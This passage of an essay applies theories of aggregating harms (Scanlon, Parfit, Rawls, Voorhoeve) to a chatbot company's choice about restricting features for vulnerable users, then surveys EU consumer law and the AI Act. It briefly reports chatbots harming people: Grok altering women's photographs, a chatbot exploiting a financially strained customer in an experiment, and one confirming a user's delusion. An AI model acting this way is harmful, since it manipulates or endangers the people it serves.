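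The best-known objection to simply adding up harms across people is an example from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other*, quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if the station waits until the match ends, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Simple addition implies that a large enough audience would justify making him wait.

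Bertram doubts that most people share Scanlon's judgment. Even for those who do, the example doesn't rule out judging actions by their outcomes, as a commenter on the forum post *Moral categories and consequentialism* points out. It might only show that harm to someone in Jones's position should have extra weight.

### Priority to the worse off

Parfit called the idea of extra weight the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Suppose each grave injury counts as 50,000 units, so the 100 injuries total 5 million. If the company simply adds up the harms, it should reject the restriction. If harm to the injured people has three times the normal weight, the total is 15 million, and the company should adopt the restriction.

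The Priority View differs from a belief in equality. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe because of how high they are, whether or not anyone else is lower down. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, even though it would help nobody. On the Priority View, it would not be an improvement in any way. A company could likewise narrow the gap between vulnerable users and everyone else by making its chatbot worse for everyone else, but the Priority View gives it no reason to.

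The company would also have to decide what "worse off" means. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off at the moment from those worse off over their whole lives. A wealthy, usually happy person in a manic episode may be worse off at the moment but not over their whole life. A chatbot company mostly sees how someone is doing now, so it may learn little from its records about who has had the harder life.

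The Priority View's main weakness as a guide is that it doesn't specify the weights. Parfit acknowledged that we have to use our judgment, and that enough benefits to the better off could outweigh benefits to the worse off. With a weight of three, the company should drop the restriction if it would annoy more than 15 million people. A large enough World Cup audience would still justify leaving Jones in the transmitter room.

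### Maximin

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the worst-off a stronger claim. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would secure equal basic liberties and then allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged. The reasoning resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. (Group DRO applies the same rule to groups of users.)

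If the 100 injured users would be the worst-off people affected, maximin requires the restriction. It would still require the restriction if only one person were spared injury and a billion were annoyed.

However, maximin ignores the size of everyone else's losses. It would favor a slight improvement for the worst-off person over sparing 10 million people a broken arm, as long as those people remained better off than that person. It can also fail to protect the few. If one other user would suffer an equally grave injury with or without the restriction, the worst outcome would be the same either way, so strict maximin gives no reason to spare the 100. A common fix is to break such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person in each case, and to continue upward until the tie is broken.

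Rawls intended his principle for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economy, not for decisions like this one. In a 1974 article he said that maximin was not meant for small-scale choices such as how a doctor should treat patients. A company that uses it to design a chatbot needs a separate argument for doing so.

### Limits on adding small claims

Scanlon asks whether each person could reasonably reject a principle, comparing objections one person at a time. No user's annoyance comes close to a grave injury, so the company should adopt the restriction however many people it annoys.

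Comparing people one at a time makes it hard to explain why numbers should ever matter. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two common judgments. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. One-by-one comparison conflicts with the first judgment, and simply adding up the harms conflicts with the second.

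Voorhoeve proposes adding up only relevant claims. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), he argues that a person's claim is relevant if we could sympathize with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We could sympathize with someone who would rather avoid being bedridden for life than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

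In the restriction case, the 10 million annoyances would therefore not count. But the company would have to check that they are all mild. Suppose the restriction stopped the chatbot from discussing sexual violence, and 10,000 of the 10 million users were survivors who relied on it for support. Their claims might well be relevant, and in that case the company would have to weigh 10,000 serious losses against 100 grave injuries.

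A test of relevance needs a cutoff, so a tiny change in how annoying the restriction is can reverse the decision. Suppose a loss has to be at least 10 units to count against a grave injury. If each of 10 million users lost 9.9 units because of the restriction, their losses would count for nothing. At 10.1 units each, their losses would count for 101 million units, about 20 times the total for the 100 injuries.

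Philosophers are still working on this problem. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) defends a threshold-based version of limited aggregation. In a thesis on Scanlon's theory, Van Gils sets out one option that limits aggregation and another that doesn't limit it but draws on several values to make the uncomfortable results easier to accept.

A complete ban on adding up small claims also seems to forbid ordinary activities. Most car trips save a modest amount of time, and driving kills some people every year. If no number of small benefits could outweigh a death, we would have to give up most driving. We would probably have to give up chatbots too, because almost any product with hundreds of millions of users will contribute to some grave injuries.

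### Known people and small risks

One answer to the driving objection is to compare people's prospects before anyone is hurt. A driver accepts a small risk of death in return for the convenience of driving, and so do most of the people the driver passes. Whether the same reasoning applies to the chatbot depends on how the risk is distributed.

The table compares two versions of the restriction case, both of which still count each injury as 50,000 units. In the first, all 10 million users face the same risk. In the second, 1,000 of them face a 10% risk and the rest face almost none.

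| | Everyone at equal risk | 1,000 people at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries without the restriction | 100 | 100 |
| Risk to each of the most exposed users | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected harm to each of them | 0.5 units | 5,000 units |
| Cost of the restriction to each of them | 1 unit | 1 unit |

When everyone is at equal risk, each user can expect to be slightly better off without the restriction, so the company could give every one of them a good reason for leaving it out. When the risk is concentrated in 1,000 users, the company couldn't justify that decision to them, because their expected harm is 5,000 times the burden the restriction would place on them. The number of injuries is the same in both cases, but in the second the company asks particular people to bear a serious risk for everyone else's convenience.

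Some theories treat the two versions alike. Simple addition rejects the restriction in both, since the totals are the same. The Priority View with a weight of three, applied to how people actually end up, requires it in both, even though each user would have reason to refuse it when everyone is at equal risk. This is a serious objection to the Priority View. According to the philosopher McCarthy, early discussions of the view mostly did not mention risk. He defends the principle behind it but argues that the view fails on ethical and conceptual grounds.

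Defenders of the Priority View can reply that 100 people will still be injured, and that an injury is just as bad when nobody could have predicted who would suffer it. They might say that an injury deserves extra weight only if it is grave, whether or not it was predictable. This reply is somewhat persuasive, especially when the people at risk don't share the benefits. The women whose photographs Grok altered gained nothing from the feature, so a company can't tell them that the convenience was worth the risk.

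Comparing prospects also gives a company an incentive not to find out who is at high risk, if the comparison uses only what the company already knows. A company that never checks could claim that each user's risk is 1 in 100,000, even if some users' risk is actually 10%. A fair comparison would have to use what the company could reasonably have found out.

### Paternalism and consent

Adults have a claim to decide for themselves what to read, write and discuss. Losing that choice may be more than an annoyance, because people can object to someone else choosing for them even when the choice does them little harm. ChatGPT users complained about this, among other things, when OpenAI sent their messages to a different model.

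Paternalism means restricting someone's choices for that person's own good. In the restriction case, the company is paternalistic toward the users at risk. Everyone else bears a small burden for other people's safety, much as careful drivers do under a speed limit. Stopping Grok from undressing people in photographs isn't paternalistic, because it protects someone other than the user making the request.

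John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others, but not for the adult's own good. In his example, if a person is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain and he knows about it, we should let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

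Mill's exceptions closely fit some chatbot users, such as the person in OpenAI's example who hasn't slept for two nights and feels able to drive for 24 hours. If that person clicks a button to accept the risks, the click is poor evidence of informed consent, because the condition that creates the danger also makes the plan seem safe. Someone whose delusion the chatbot has confirmed is also badly placed to judge whether the chatbot is misleading them.

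Most vulnerable people can still make their own decisions. Depression or loneliness doesn't in itself remove that ability, and impaired judgment may be limited to one subject or last only a few days. Detection errors make overriding people harder to justify, because a company that overrode everyone it flagged might mostly be overruling people whose judgment was sound.

Asking people in advance avoids part of this problem. Someone who has had manic episodes could decide, while well, that the chatbot should contact a friend or refuse certain requests if signs of mania return. OpenAI's Trusted Contact works roughly this way.

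High-risk users may also have the most to lose from a restriction. A person who can't afford therapy may discuss self-harm only with a chatbot, and might turn to a less careful product if it refused to talk. In the second version of the restriction case, 900 of the 1,000 high-risk users would never have been injured. If the restriction deprived each of the 1,000 of more than 5,000 units of benefit, they would be worse off on average. The company therefore needs to consider how the chatbot helps these users as well as how it endangers them.

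### The average and the vulnerable consumer in EU law

European law uses an average standard but makes an exception for vulnerable people. Under the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), courts normally judge a business practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The test is not statistical, so judges have to decide how a typical consumer would react. The EU's Court of Justice clarified in 2024 that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

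On this standard alone, a practice that misled only a small minority could be lawful. The directive therefore has a separate test for practices likely to distort the behavior only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the business could reasonably be expected to foresee this, even if it didn't, courts judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group.

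The group's average can still hide harm to some of its members. If a sales tactic misled one in 50 people with a particular illness, the average member of that group might be unaffected.

The directive covers economic decisions, such as whether to buy or keep a subscription, and leaves health and safety to other laws. It would apply more readily to a companion app that pressured a lonely person to keep paying than to one that gave bad advice about self-harm. When courts decide whether a practice is aggressive, they also consider whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgment. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot treated a customer who was short of money in a similar way, but a court might have to decide whether a company "knows" what a customer has told only its chatbot.

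### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The EU's AI Act goes further by covering physical and psychological harm as well as financial harm. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts their behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company doesn't intend the harm, according to the text the Council of the European Union published in 2024.

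The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. They also say that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children and other vulnerable groups. Toys, games and assistants that benefit these groups remain legal unless they meet all the conditions of the ban.

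The guidelines' position on small harms is close to Voorhoeve's. The number of people affected can help show that harm is significant, but the effect on each individual must also be material and significant. A grave injury to one person could therefore qualify as significant harm, even though mild annoyance to ten million people would not.

The list of protected vulnerabilities leaves gaps. The guidelines say that loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it. A lonely widow of 68 might qualify because of her age, but a lonely man of 42 would need another ground. The Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques may still cover the exploitation of loneliness. The guidelines also describe disability as a long-term impairment, so a person having a first, brief manic episode might not qualify.

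A July 2026 amendment left the wording of this ban unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but added a ban on systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Developers can break the new rule if such images are a foreseeable result of a system's design and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The rule doesn't weigh the harm to the person depicted against users' enjoyment, however many users there are.

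The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, a legal category covering certain listed uses of AI. Providers will have to consider whether these systems are likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. When the Commission decides whether to add a use to the list, it must consider how many people the use could harm and whether the harm would fall disproportionately on one group.

Courts have had little chance to settle how the EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability applies. The ban took effect in February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year later, no authority had announced any enforcement action under it or the Act's other original bans. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* says that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.
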